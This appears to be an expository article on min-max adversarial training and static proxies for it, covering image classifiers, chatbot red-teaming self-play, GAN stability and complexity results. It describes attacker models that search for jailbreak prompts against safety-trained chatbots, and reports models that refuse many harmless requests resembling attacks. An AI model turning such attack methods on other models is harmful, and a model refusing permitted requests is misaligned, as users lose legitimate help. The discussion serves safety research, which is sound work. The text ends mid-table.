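# When cheap static proxies can replace unstable min-max optimization in safety training

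## Worst-case training and its cheaper substitutes

Worst-case training trains a machine-learning model to perform acceptably on the hardest cases an opponent can find, not only on typical ones. Engineers use it to make image classifiers resist tampering, to make chatbots refuse disguised requests for dangerous help, and to prepare robots for conditions that differ from those in their simulator. In the usual method, a procedure called the attacker searches for failures, and the model, called the defender, trains on whatever the attacker finds. This takes a lot of computation and is sometimes unstable, so many developers replace the attacker with something that stays fixed throughout training, such as an extra term in the training loss or a collection of old attacks. How much protection remains varies greatly between settings.

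Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the contest the form that much later work on image classifiers uses, drawing on a tradition in statistics that goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. In slightly simplified notation, their min-max objective is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x, \delta)\Big]$$

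For a chatbot whose user is trying to make it misbehave, θ stands for the chatbot's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training case x is a request the chatbot should refuse, such as one for help stealing a password. The user's change to that request is δ, which could be a rewording, a false pretext or a role-play. The uncertainty set S contains every change the user can make, such as any rewording under 500 words that keeps the original aim. The loss L is high when the chatbot gives the harmful help and low when it declines. For each request, the max selects the most damaging change in S. E averages those worst losses over all requests, and the min selects the parameters that make the average as low as possible.

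A low value of this objective amounts to a guarantee that covers only what is in S. If S contains only text and the user may also upload images, the guarantee does not cover the images.

The same structure recurs in settings that otherwise have little in common, with a different object in the place of δ.

| Setting | What the adversary chooses | What counts as a high loss |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation | A discriminator, a second network that separates real images from generated ones | The discriminator spots the generated images |
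| Image classification | A small change to the pixels | A wrong label |
| Language-model red-teaming | A prompt | A harmful reply |
| Reinforcement learning in a simulator | The simulator's dynamics, such as friction or mass | Failure at the task |
| Training on a learned reward | A reward function that fits the available human judgments | Behavior that this reward function rates badly |
| Release of an open model | A fine-tuning run, meaning further training by an outsider | Recovery of a harmful ability |

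### The two loops and Danskin's theorem

In practice, the objective is optimized with two nested loops. The inner loop holds the model fixed and searches S for a δ that gives a high loss. The outer loop then holds δ fixed and adjusts θ to lower that loss, and the search starts again on the updated model. For image classifiers, the inner loop is usually projected gradient descent, which takes small steps that raise the loss while staying within S. For language models, the attacker is often a second model that keeps learning throughout the run. For example, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) freezes the defender while the attacker trains for a set number of steps, then freezes the attacker while the defender trains. The paper compares this arrangement to the generator and discriminator used in image generation.

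The outer loop seems to face an awkward calculation. When θ changes, the worst δ changes with it, so an update might have to account for how the entire search would have gone at slightly different parameters. A theorem that J. M. Danskin published in 1967, in a book on weapons allocation, removes the difficulty. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example and δ* for the change that attains it. If δ* is unique and the loss varies smoothly with θ, then

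$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_{\theta} L(\theta, x, \delta^{*})$$

The procedure is to find the worst attack δ*, hold it fixed, and update the model as if that attack were an ordinary training example. Near θ, the worst-case loss and the loss under δ* are equal to first order, so they have the same gradient at θ.

Min-max training depends on evaluating the gradient at the true maximizer. A weak search trains the model against the wrong point, and training can then fail completely. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-parameter example in an appendix. The loss is max(θx′, 0)², and the attacker may pick any x′ between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst choice is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2, so training would push θ down. But the loss is flat in x′ at x′ = 0, and a search that halts wherever the slope vanishes can halt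 there. The gradient with respect to θ is zero at that point, so training stops with a measured loss of zero while the worst-case loss is still 1.

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The search finds only approximate maximizers, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, and common network components have points where no gradient exists. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems and defended the method with experiments in which the loss on attacked examples fell consistently during training.

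They also wrongly concluded, as a corollary, that stepping against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss, even when several attacks tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample that holds at every learning rate. A made-up case with two parameters, a and b, shows the problem. Suppose two attacks have losses 2a + b and b − a, and training is at a = b = 0, where they tie. A small gradient step against the first attack lowers a by two units and b by one. The first loss falls by five units but the second rises by one, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering b alone would have reduced both. The right update depends on all the tied attacks together, a point that *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) extends to language tasks. It is unclear how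 much this matters in practice. Latorre and colleagues' corrected update gave faster gains early in training on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, but the ordinary recipe still did better on one common type of network, and they could not explain why.

### Policies, reward models and equilibrium

Work on chatbots and robots describes the contest with a few terms from game theory and reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A chatbot's policy assigns probabilities to replies given a prompt, and an attacker's policy assigns probabilities to prompts. A reward model is a trained model that scores behavior, standing in for a human judge. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write the chatbot contest with an attacker policy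 π_A, a defender policy π_D and a reward r between −1 and 1:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(\text{prompt}, \text{reply})\big]$$

Reward has replaced loss, so the defender now maximizes.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither side gains by changing its policy alone. If U(δ, θ) is the attacker's payoff and the defender's loss, the pair (δ*, θ*) is an equilibrium when U(δ, θ*) ≤ U(δ*, θ*) ≤ U(δ*, θ) for every alternative δ and θ. Liu and colleagues prove that, if a flat refusal earns zero reward, a defender at equilibrium responds safely to any prompt. The defender could always refuse everything, so its average reward at equilibrium cannot be negative. No prompt can push that average lower, or the attacker would already be using it.

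Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that this guarantee covers only averages, so a defender could occasionally answer a prompt harmfully if its other replies compensated. They prefer subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. Every reply such a defender might produce is then safe. Both theorems describe an end point that training may never reach, and in both, "safe" means rated safe by the reward model.

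### What can stand in for the search

A static proxy is a penalty, dataset or rule that replaces the inner loop and requires no search against the current model.

Fixed penalties add a term to the loss that discourages some property associated with fragility. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) penalizes the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels of unaltered images. The reasoning is that if the loss were linear in the pixels, an attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε could raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The penalty discourages a large sum directly, so training doesn't have to search for the worst-case change to each image.

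Safety training for language models usually uses fixed data. Developers collect attacks from human testers or known jailbreak methods, then train the model to refuse them. Cautious decision rules instead assume the worst case when choosing an action. For example, a robot that cannot determine whether a floor is slippery plans as though it is. Researchers call this pessimism, which means choosing as if uncertain quantities had low values.

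Several compromises fall between these and a full inner loop. Developers can train an attacker, have it generate a batch of attacks once, and use the batch as a dataset. Those attacks come from a search, but the search targeted an earlier version of the model than the one being trained. A frozen attacker generates new attacks throughout the run but doesn't learn from the results. A one-step attack uses the current model but takes a single gradient step where a full search would take many. These methods differ in how hard they search and whether they keep up with the model as it changes, and a method can be strong in one respect and weak in the other.

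Wen and colleagues compared several points on this scale using one chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before any of this training, adversarial prompts from a public benchmark succeeded 70.1% of the time. Training on plain harmful prompts, with no attacker, cut that to 12.7%, as did training against a frozen attacker. Training against an attacker that kept learning cut it only to 19.8%, but the resulting model complied most often with harmless requests that resemble attacks. It complied with 96.8% of them, compared with 91.6% for the model trained against the frozen attacker and 49.6% for the model trained without an attacker. The model trained without an attacker still answered 99.6% of plainly worded safe questions, so it had probably learned to refuse anything in disguise.

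### The share of the robust gain

A natural way to grade a proxy is to ask how much of adversarial training's improvement it delivers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{proxy} - \text{undefended}}{\text{adversarial training} - \text{undefended}}$$

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. On ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark, with pixel changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range, the undefended model scored 0%, the model trained with Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalty scored 51.58%, and the adversarially trained model scored 56.12%. The penalty therefore achieved about 92% of the gain from adversarial training. With pixel changes half as large, it achieved 98%, though this comparison may favor the penalty because the adversarially trained model had trained for the larger changes.

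These figures are credible because all the models faced AutoAttack, a suite that searches for bad pixel changes against whichever model is under test. Some of its attacks use no gradients, which matters because a defense can shrink a model's gradients, making bad changes harder to find with gradient-based attacks, without making the model harder to fool. A share measured with a weaker attack can be worthless, as Mądry and colleagues' results for a wide network on CIFAR10 show.

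| Training | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Against one-step attacks | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Against 7-step attacks | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With one-step training as the substitute and 7-step training as the standard, the substitute's share is 267% under the one-step attack and −8% under the 20-step attack. The network trained on one-step attacks had overfitted to the narrow range of changes they produce and had no resistance to anything else.

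The chatbot figures above should be read with similar caution. Training on plain prompts achieved 114% of the full loop's reduction in attack success, but the test used a fixed list of attacks that no one had adapted to the trained model, and the model refused half the harmless lookalikes. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that models trained on fixed attacks remain open to attackers who change strategy. The share of the gain captured by a proxy is meaningful only if both models face the same strong adaptive attack, one optimized against the particular defense, and both are still useful after training.

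### Three complaints about inner loops

Critics of adversarial training often conflate three complaints: it takes too much compute, it is unstable, and its adversary is weak or targets the wrong thing. Replacing the inner loop with a dataset of old attacks addresses the first two, because it removes both the search and the adversary's reactions to the model. It doesn't fix a weak adversary, because the dataset is in effect an adversary that has stopped searching for new attacks.

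The extra time that worst-case training takes varies more than is often assumed. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed ordinary training at 0.75 seconds per batch, their penalty at 1.85 and adversarial training with a three-step search at 2.94. The penalty is faster than the search but still takes about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. For chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that self-play, in which attacker and defender both learn from playing each other, took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks. When they added the same supplementary training on ordinary conversations to both methods, the difference in total time disappeared.

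Training can be unstable even when the attacker always finds the worst-case attack. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied a linear classifier whose worst-case attack has an exact formula. They proved that when the two sides take turns playing their best responses to each other, the classifier's weights on easily shifted features can keep reversing and never settle, even though a robust equilibrium exists. A stronger attacker would not help, because the attacker is already optimal, but changing how the two sides take turns might. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a method that trains attacker and defender language models concurrently, partly out of concern about alternating updates.

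An adversary with the wrong objective is a subtler problem than a weak one, because it can search perfectly and still miss the classifier's errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) attributes this problem to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels and the attacker can cause either of two outcomes. In the first, the classifier spreads its probability almost evenly but still answers correctly, because the correct label is barely ahead at just over 0.1%. The loss is about 6.9. In the second, the correct label gets just under 50% and a wrong label just over, so the classifier answers incorrectly with a loss of only about 0.7. An attacker that maximizes cross-entropy picks the first outcome and misses the error.

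To fix this, Robey and colleagues keep the inner loop but change what it maximizes. Their attacker maximizes the margin by which some wrong label beats the right one, while the defender still minimizes cross-entropy, so their objectives are no longer exact opposites. On CIFAR10, the method matched the robustness of standard adversarial training and avoided robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images declines late in training. A dataset of attacks gathered by maximizing cross-entropy would have the same weakness as the original attacker, and no later search would correct it.

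## Why attacker and defender updates can fail to settle

Ordinary training lowers a single loss, so progress is easy to check. In a min-max problem, every update by the attacker or defender changes what counts as an improvement for the other. Both can keep improving against their current opponent without getting closer to a solution.

### One number against one number

Suppose the defender chooses x to make f(x, y) = xy small, and the attacker chooses y to make it large. The only Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) derives essentially this objective from a linear image generator and a linear discriminator.

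The gradient with respect to x is y, and the gradient with respect to y is x. If both sides step at the same time with step size η, then

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2)$$

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every step, whatever the starting point. With η = 0.1, the factor is √1.01, or about 1.005, which compounds to a 145-fold increase over 1,000 steps. The distance grows because each step is at right angles to the line back to the solution, and a straight step along a circle's tangent ends outside the circle. Smaller steps only slow the spiral. With η = 0.01, it takes 10,000 steps to turn through about the same angle, and the distance still grows by 65%.

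If the sides take turns, the attacker responds to the defender's new position: y′ = y + ηx′. Substitution shows that x² + y² − ηxy keeps the same value after every round. For η below 2, the points that share a value form an ellipse around the solution, so the pair (x, y) circles the solution forever without reaching it. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 63 rounds, and the distance from the solution varies by about 5%. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* found the same split between divergence and cycling across this family of problems. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that alternating play keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began.

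A method called extragradient, which G. M. Korpelevich published in 1976, does converge. Each side takes a trial step, computes its gradient at the trial point, then goes back and makes the real step with that gradient. The trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the real step is

$$x' = x - \eta(y+\eta x) = (1-\eta^2)x - \eta y$$

$$y' = y + \eta(x-\eta y) = (1-\eta^2)y + \eta x$$

The cross terms cancel again, and the squared distance changes by a factor of (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. With η = 0.1, this factor is 0.9901, so each step multiplies the distance by √0.9901. After 1,000 steps, about 0.7% of the original distance remains.

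The improvement comes from the small terms −η²x and −η²y, which pull each side toward zero. Plain simultaneous steps would produce the same updates if the objective were xy + (η/2)x² − (η/2)y², which penalizes both sides for large values. Extragradient gets the steadying effect of that penalty without changing the objective. This matters in larger problems, where adding a penalty can move the solution.

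### Rotation and the Jacobian

The same analysis works near a solution of a larger problem. Let v be the direction in which all the parameters move, downhill for the defender and uphill for the attacker. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of v, and it records how a change in any parameter alters the movement of every other. Suppose J has an eigenvalue a + bi. One simultaneous step then multiplies the corresponding part of the error by 1 + η(a + bi), whose squared size is

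$$1 + 2\eta a + \eta^2(a^2+b^2)$$

If an eigenvalue a + bi has a negative real part a, that part pulls the parameters inward. The imaginary part b makes them rotate, and because each update is a straight-line step, the rotation always pushes them outward. The error shrinks only if a is negative and the step size η is below −2a/(a² + b²). For the objective xy, the eigenvalues are i and −i, so a = 0 and no positive step size works. The Dirac-GAN, a toy generative model with one parameter on each side, has the same problem.

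Rotation slows training even when there is some inward pull. With a pull of a = −0.1 and rotation of b = 1, the largest step size that still converges is just under 0.2. With b = 10, it is about 0.002, which makes training about a hundred times slower. Ordinary minimization avoids this because its Jacobian is symmetric and so has only real eigenvalues.

### Who moves first

In the xy example, the order of play affects the path but not the solution. The same is true of every convex-concave problem on closed, bounded, convex sets. In a convex-concave problem, the loss curves upward or is flat in the defender's parameters, and curves downward or is flat in the attacker's. Neural network losses don't have this shape, so the order of play can change the solution.

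Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a small example. The defender picks x and the attacker picks y, both between 0 and 1, and the defender's loss is (x − y)². If the attacker commits first, the defender copies its number and the loss is 0. If the defender commits first, the leader-follower solution is for the defender to pick 1/2 and the attacker to pick 0 or 1, which gives a loss of 1/4. No pair of numbers is a Nash equilibrium, because the defender gains by matching y if the numbers differ, and the attacker gains by moving away if they match. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, note that a leader-follower solution exists for any continuous loss on closed, bounded sets, while sin(x + y) has no local or global Nash equilibrium.

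Letting the players randomize can restore equilibrium. In the (x − y)² game, an attacker that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability is in equilibrium with a defender that plays 1/2. The policies in the chatbot games described earlier can randomize this way.

Jin and colleagues argue that adversarial training is a leader-follower game, because the developer picks a classifier and the attacker then responds to it. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (2021) likewise states that most applications aim to minimize the worst-case loss, which is a different goal from finding an equilibrium. Small gradient steps can settle without minimizing the worst-case loss. If the (x − y)² game starts at x = 0.4 and y = 0.6 and both sides move simultaneously, both numbers rise until the attacker reaches 1, and then the defender catches up. Training settles at x = 1 with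 a measured loss of 0. The worst-case loss there is 1, four times the lowest the defender could have guaranteed, so a flat loss curve is weak evidence of robustness.

### How hard the general problem is

At an approximate stationary point, neither side can gain more than a small amount ε according to its local gradient. Such a point always exists for a smooth loss on a box, but it may be a poor solution, as the last example showed. Theorists have asked how much computation it takes to find one. For ordinary minimization, about 1/ε² gradient evaluations are enough.

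Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the min-max version is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, though no one knows an efficient way to find it. In the standard example, you are given the start of one path in a huge network of one-way paths, along with a rule for finding each point's neighbors, and must find another endpoint. One must exist, but the path may be exponentially long. The hardness result depends on the assumption, usually written PPAD ≠ P, that some problems in PPAD have no efficient algorithm.

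They also proved a bound that needs no such assumption. In the worst case, any algorithm that can only evaluate the loss and its gradient needs a number of evaluations that grows exponentially in the dimension, in 1/ε or in one of the constants that measure how sharply the loss varies. They attribute this to the lack of a measure of progress in min-max problems. In minimization, the loss falls along any path of improvements, so its value measures how far training has progressed. In a min-max problem, the loss rises and falls as the two sides take turns, and a path of improvements can return to its start.

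However, both results relied on joint constraints, where one side's choice limits what the other may do. Adversarial training of image classifiers has no such constraints, because the permitted pixel changes don't depend on the network's weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) simplified the proof and extended it to losses as simple as xy in many dimensions, but it still needed joint constraints.

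Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed the gap by proving PPAD-hardness when each side has its own separate constraints. They too assume PPAD ≠ P. Three more results followed within the year:

- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, proved an exponential lower bound on evaluations with separate constraints. It requires no unproven assumption.
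- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic losses in which each variable appears in at most three terms. This again assumes PPAD ≠ P.
- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, studied one variable per side. Without any assumption, they showed that a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of 1/√ε evaluations, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the minimum by about 3.2. They also ruled out algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits, on the assumption that CLS, a class inside PPAD, contains problems with no efficient algorithm.

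None of these min-max results depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many bounds built on ETH survive in slightly weaker form under an older hypothesis. A separate assumption, PPAD-ETH, appears in related work such as *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026). It concerns the path problem that defines PPAD, and the refutation of ETH does not settle it.

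These theorems show that some losses defeat every efficient algorithm, but not that the loss of a particular chatbot or classifier is one of them. The problem becomes tractable if the loss is concave in the attacker's choice, even when it is irregular in the defender's. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that needs only about 1/ε² steps for losses that are irregular on both sides, provided they meet certain regularity conditions. Large networks may or may not meet those conditions. No update rule can be guaranteed to work for every loss, so each remedy's guarantee depends on some extra structure.

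### Changing the update rule

Several remedies keep both the objective and the attacker. The table shows what they do to xy with step size 0.1.

| Update | Distance from solution after 1,000 updates | Gradient evaluations per update |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 145 times the start | 1 |
| Alternating | Within about 5% of the start | 1 |
| Alternating, averaged over all positions | At most about 2% of the start | 1 |
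| Extragradient | 0.7% of the start | 2 |
| Optimistic | 0.6% of the start | 1 |
| Paired forward and backward steps | 0.7% of the start | 1 |

Extragradient's guarantee covers smooth convex-concave problems with exact gradients. With a constant step size, the size of the gradient after T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, according to *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes* (2026). Each update needs a second gradient evaluation, which for a chatbot could mean generating and scoring a second batch of conversations.

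Optimistic methods avoid the extra evaluation by reusing the previous gradient as a forecast. Each side steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one. Gidel and colleagues proved that a version of this converges at a geometric rate when the problem consistently pulls the updates toward a solution. They also tried averaging and lookahead steps on an image generator, with a useful but modest gain of 4–6% over an earlier result on two standard quality scores.

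Averaging doesn't change the updates, but takes the mean of all past positions as the answer. This works when the updates cycle, because positions on opposite sides cancel. It fails for simultaneous updates on xy, where each position is farther from the origin than the last. Averaging is also hard to justify for neural networks, since averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. Shugart and Altschuler (2025) raise this objection for image generators in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*.

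Shugart and Altschuler's own remedy changes nothing except the step sizes. On xy, the defender steps forward by h while the attacker steps backward by h, and then they swap. After both steps,

$$x'' = (1-h^2)x, \qquad y'' = (1-h^2)y$$

The rotation cancels, leaving only the inward pull. Shugart and Altschuler prove that plain gradient steps cannot converge on the objective xy if the step sizes are never negative, always equal for the two sides, or constant over time. They also show that a randomized version of the schedule matches the known convergence rates of extragradient on convex-concave problems, although that guarantee covers the best point visited, not necessarily the last.

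Updates can also fail to settle because both sides learn at the same rate. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the defender chooses x to minimize f = −x² + 5xy − y², and the attacker chooses y to maximize it. If the attacker responds optimally, the loss is 5.25x², so the defender should choose x = 0. But if the attacker stays at y = 0, the defender can lower the loss by moving away from x = 0. With both learning rates equal to 1, the eigenvalues of the gradient dynamics at x = y = 0 are purely imaginary, and simultaneous steps spiral outward. Halving the defender's rate, so that the attacker learns twice as fast, changes their real part to −0.5, and small enough steps converge.

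Jin and colleagues prove that, as the attacker's speed relative to the defender's grows without limit, the stable resting points become exactly the local leader-follower solutions, apart from degenerate cases in which the loss has no curvature in some direction the attacker can move. The result doesn't guarantee that training reaches these points. The function xy is one of the degenerate cases, and training on it still spirals with unequal positive learning rates. Making the attacker relatively faster also means slowing the defender's learning or running more attacker steps for each defender step.

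The remaining option is to nearly solve the inner problem before each defender update, as people try to do when training image classifiers. If the loss is again xy but y is limited to between −1 and 1, the attacker's best response is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so the worst-case loss is |x|. A defender that starts at x = 1 and takes steps of 0.1 reaches 0 in ten steps, then stays within 0.1 of it. For the general case, Jin and colleagues bound the expected squared gradient of a smoothed worst-case loss by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of defender updates, and the second is a multiple of the attacker's search error, which more defender updates cannot remove.

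Jin and colleagues' guarantee applies to a defender that takes small steps, so it is consistent with Balcan and colleagues' example of instability under perfect attacks, where the defender jumps straight to its best response. The guarantee also requires the attacker to come close to the worst case over the whole uncertainty set. This requirement is harder to meet because no general method can guarantee such an attacker for a neural network.

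### Stability without an attacker

Removing the attacker also stops the rotation, because what remains is ordinary minimization. If x and y are both limited to the range from −1 to 1 and the defender trains only on one old attack, y = 1, it moves steadily to x = −1 and stops there with a measured loss of −1. But an attacker can switch to y = −1, so the worst-case loss is 1, the highest possible. The solution of the unstable game was x = 0, with a worst-case loss of 0. A fixed penalty on |x| would have been as stable as training on the old attack and would have led to that solution, because |x| happens to be the worst-case loss.

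Instability therefore depends on the update rule as well as the objective. On the same function xy, one rule diverged 145-fold, while another converged almost completely with no more gradient evaluations. Some failures have other causes, such as a chatbot attacker that keeps repeating one successful trick, and a better update rule may not fix them. Still, oscillation alone does not justify removing the adversary without evidence that the replacement tracks the worst-case loss, or that the search uses more compute than its protection is worth.

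## Stabilizing or replacing the game in image generation

Researchers in image generation have tried to fix this instability both by constraining the adversary and by removing it.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has two parts. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z, called noise, into an image. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police. With x standing for a real image, the objective is

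$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training the discriminator to completion before every generator update would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset, so Goodfellow and colleagues alternated single updates of the two networks.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula. If an image has density p_data(x) in the data and p_g(x) in the generator's output, then D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)). An image three times as common in the data as in the generator's output gets 0.75. Putting D* back into the objective gives

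$$\max_D V = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}, p_g)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are. It is zero only when they are identical, in which case the discriminator's best output is ½ for every image.

Real training often falls short of this because of mode collapse, in which the generator turns many different noise inputs into the same few images. Suppose the training photos are half cats and half dogs. A generator that has learned to draw convincing cats may draw nothing else. The discriminator then becomes more likely to label cat images as fake, the generator switches to dogs, and the cycle can repeat without the generator ever producing a mix of both.

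### A GAN with two parameters

The smallest example of the problem is the Dirac-GAN, which Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, used to test stabilizing methods. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives a point x the score ψx, where a higher score means "more likely generated". The objective is

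$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0), \qquad f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$$

The solution is θ = ψ = 0. The slope of f at zero is ½, so near the solution the objective is ψθ/2 plus a constant, which is the earlier xy game at half strength. With θ moving downhill and ψ uphill, the Jacobian there and its eigenvalues are

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \pm\tfrac{i}{2}$$

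The parameters therefore rotate around the solution, as they did in the xy game. When the generator reaches 0, the discriminator usually still has a slope, which pushes the generator past 0. Nothing flattens that slope while the generator is at 0, because the discriminator gives the point 0 a score of 0 for every value of ψ. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the same thing happens with photographs, which occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel arrays. A discriminator can be steep in the directions that lead out of that region without doing any worse on real images.

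Solving the inner problem first doesn't help here. For any θ other than 0, the discriminator can keep raising its payoff toward −log 2 by making ψ larger, whether θ is 0.01 or 100. The worst-case loss drops only at θ = 0, so it gives the generator no direction to move in.

A gradient penalty fixes this by charging the discriminator for steepness. In the Dirac-GAN the discriminator's slope is ψ, so the penalty subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from its payoff, where γ sets the strength. That puts −γ in the bottom right corner of the Jacobian, and the eigenvalues become

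$$\lambda = -\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac14}$$

| Penalty γ | Eigenvalues | Behavior near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Rotation with no inward pull |
| 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.49i | Inward spiral |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Inward with no rotation |
| 2 | −0.13 and −1.87 | No rotation, but slow in one direction |

Every positive γ gives the eigenvalues negative real parts, so training converges if the steps are small enough. The penalty also does not move the solution, because the discriminator's slope is already zero there. WGAN-GP, an earlier and popular method, pushes the slope toward 1 instead, and Mescheder and colleagues found that it does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. They acknowledge that it has worked well on real images, so any conclusions from a two-parameter model should be tentative.

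### Restraining the discriminator in full-size networks

For real GANs, Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions of the penalty. R1 penalizes the squared gradient of the discriminator's score at real images, and R2 penalizes it at generated images. They proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. In their experiments on photographs, GANs without a penalty soon collapsed to a few modes, while R1 gave stable training on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels.

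Spectral normalization limits the discriminator's steepness by rescaling its weights. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, the most it can stretch any input. If two layers can stretch their inputs by factors of 3 and 4, the pair can stretch them by up to 12. After normalization, the pair's limit is 1. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) notes that the method takes almost no computation and that the limit holds for every possible image, whereas a gradient penalty acts only at the points where training applies it.

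Limiting how steep the discriminator can be is weaker than pushing it to be flat, though. In the Dirac-GAN, exact normalization would fix the discriminator's slope at 1 or −1, so the slope could never reach the zero that the solution requires. Larger discriminators can be flat in places even with normalized layers, but normalization alone doesn't push them toward flatness.

Both techniques are fixed rules, but neither replaces the inner loop. The discriminator still trains against the current generator.

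### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, combined R1 and R2 with a loss descended from Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*. An ordinary discriminator scores each image alone. In their model, R3GAN, it scores generated images relative to real ones, with f as above:

$$\min_G\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{z,x}\big[f(D(G(z)) - D(x))\big]$$

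The discriminator's loss also includes both penalties. The pairing is meant to prevent mode collapse. Under the ordinary loss, the discriminator can get by with a single boundary between real and generated images, and the generator can respond by moving all its images just across it. Comparing real and generated images in pairs keeps a boundary near every real image, so the generator no longer lowers its loss by leaving out part of the data.

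Huang and colleagues prove that the paired loss does not always converge by itself, and that adding either R1 or R2 makes it converge near the solution, again by showing that the eigenvalues have negative real parts. But their experiment shows that this local guarantee can be of little use at the start of training. On StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, R1 alone failed with both losses, and changing its strength from 0.1 to 100 did not fix the paired loss. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, so a penalty on real images does little to stop the discriminator becoming extremely steep around the generated ones. With both penalties, the ordinary loss recovered 693 of the 1,000 kinds and the paired loss recovered all of them.

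Researchers usually measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a pretrained classifier's features for real and generated images. A lower FID is better. R3GAN generates each image in one pass through its network.

| Dataset | R3GAN's FID | Best FID of a diffusion model in the comparison | Passes for that diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
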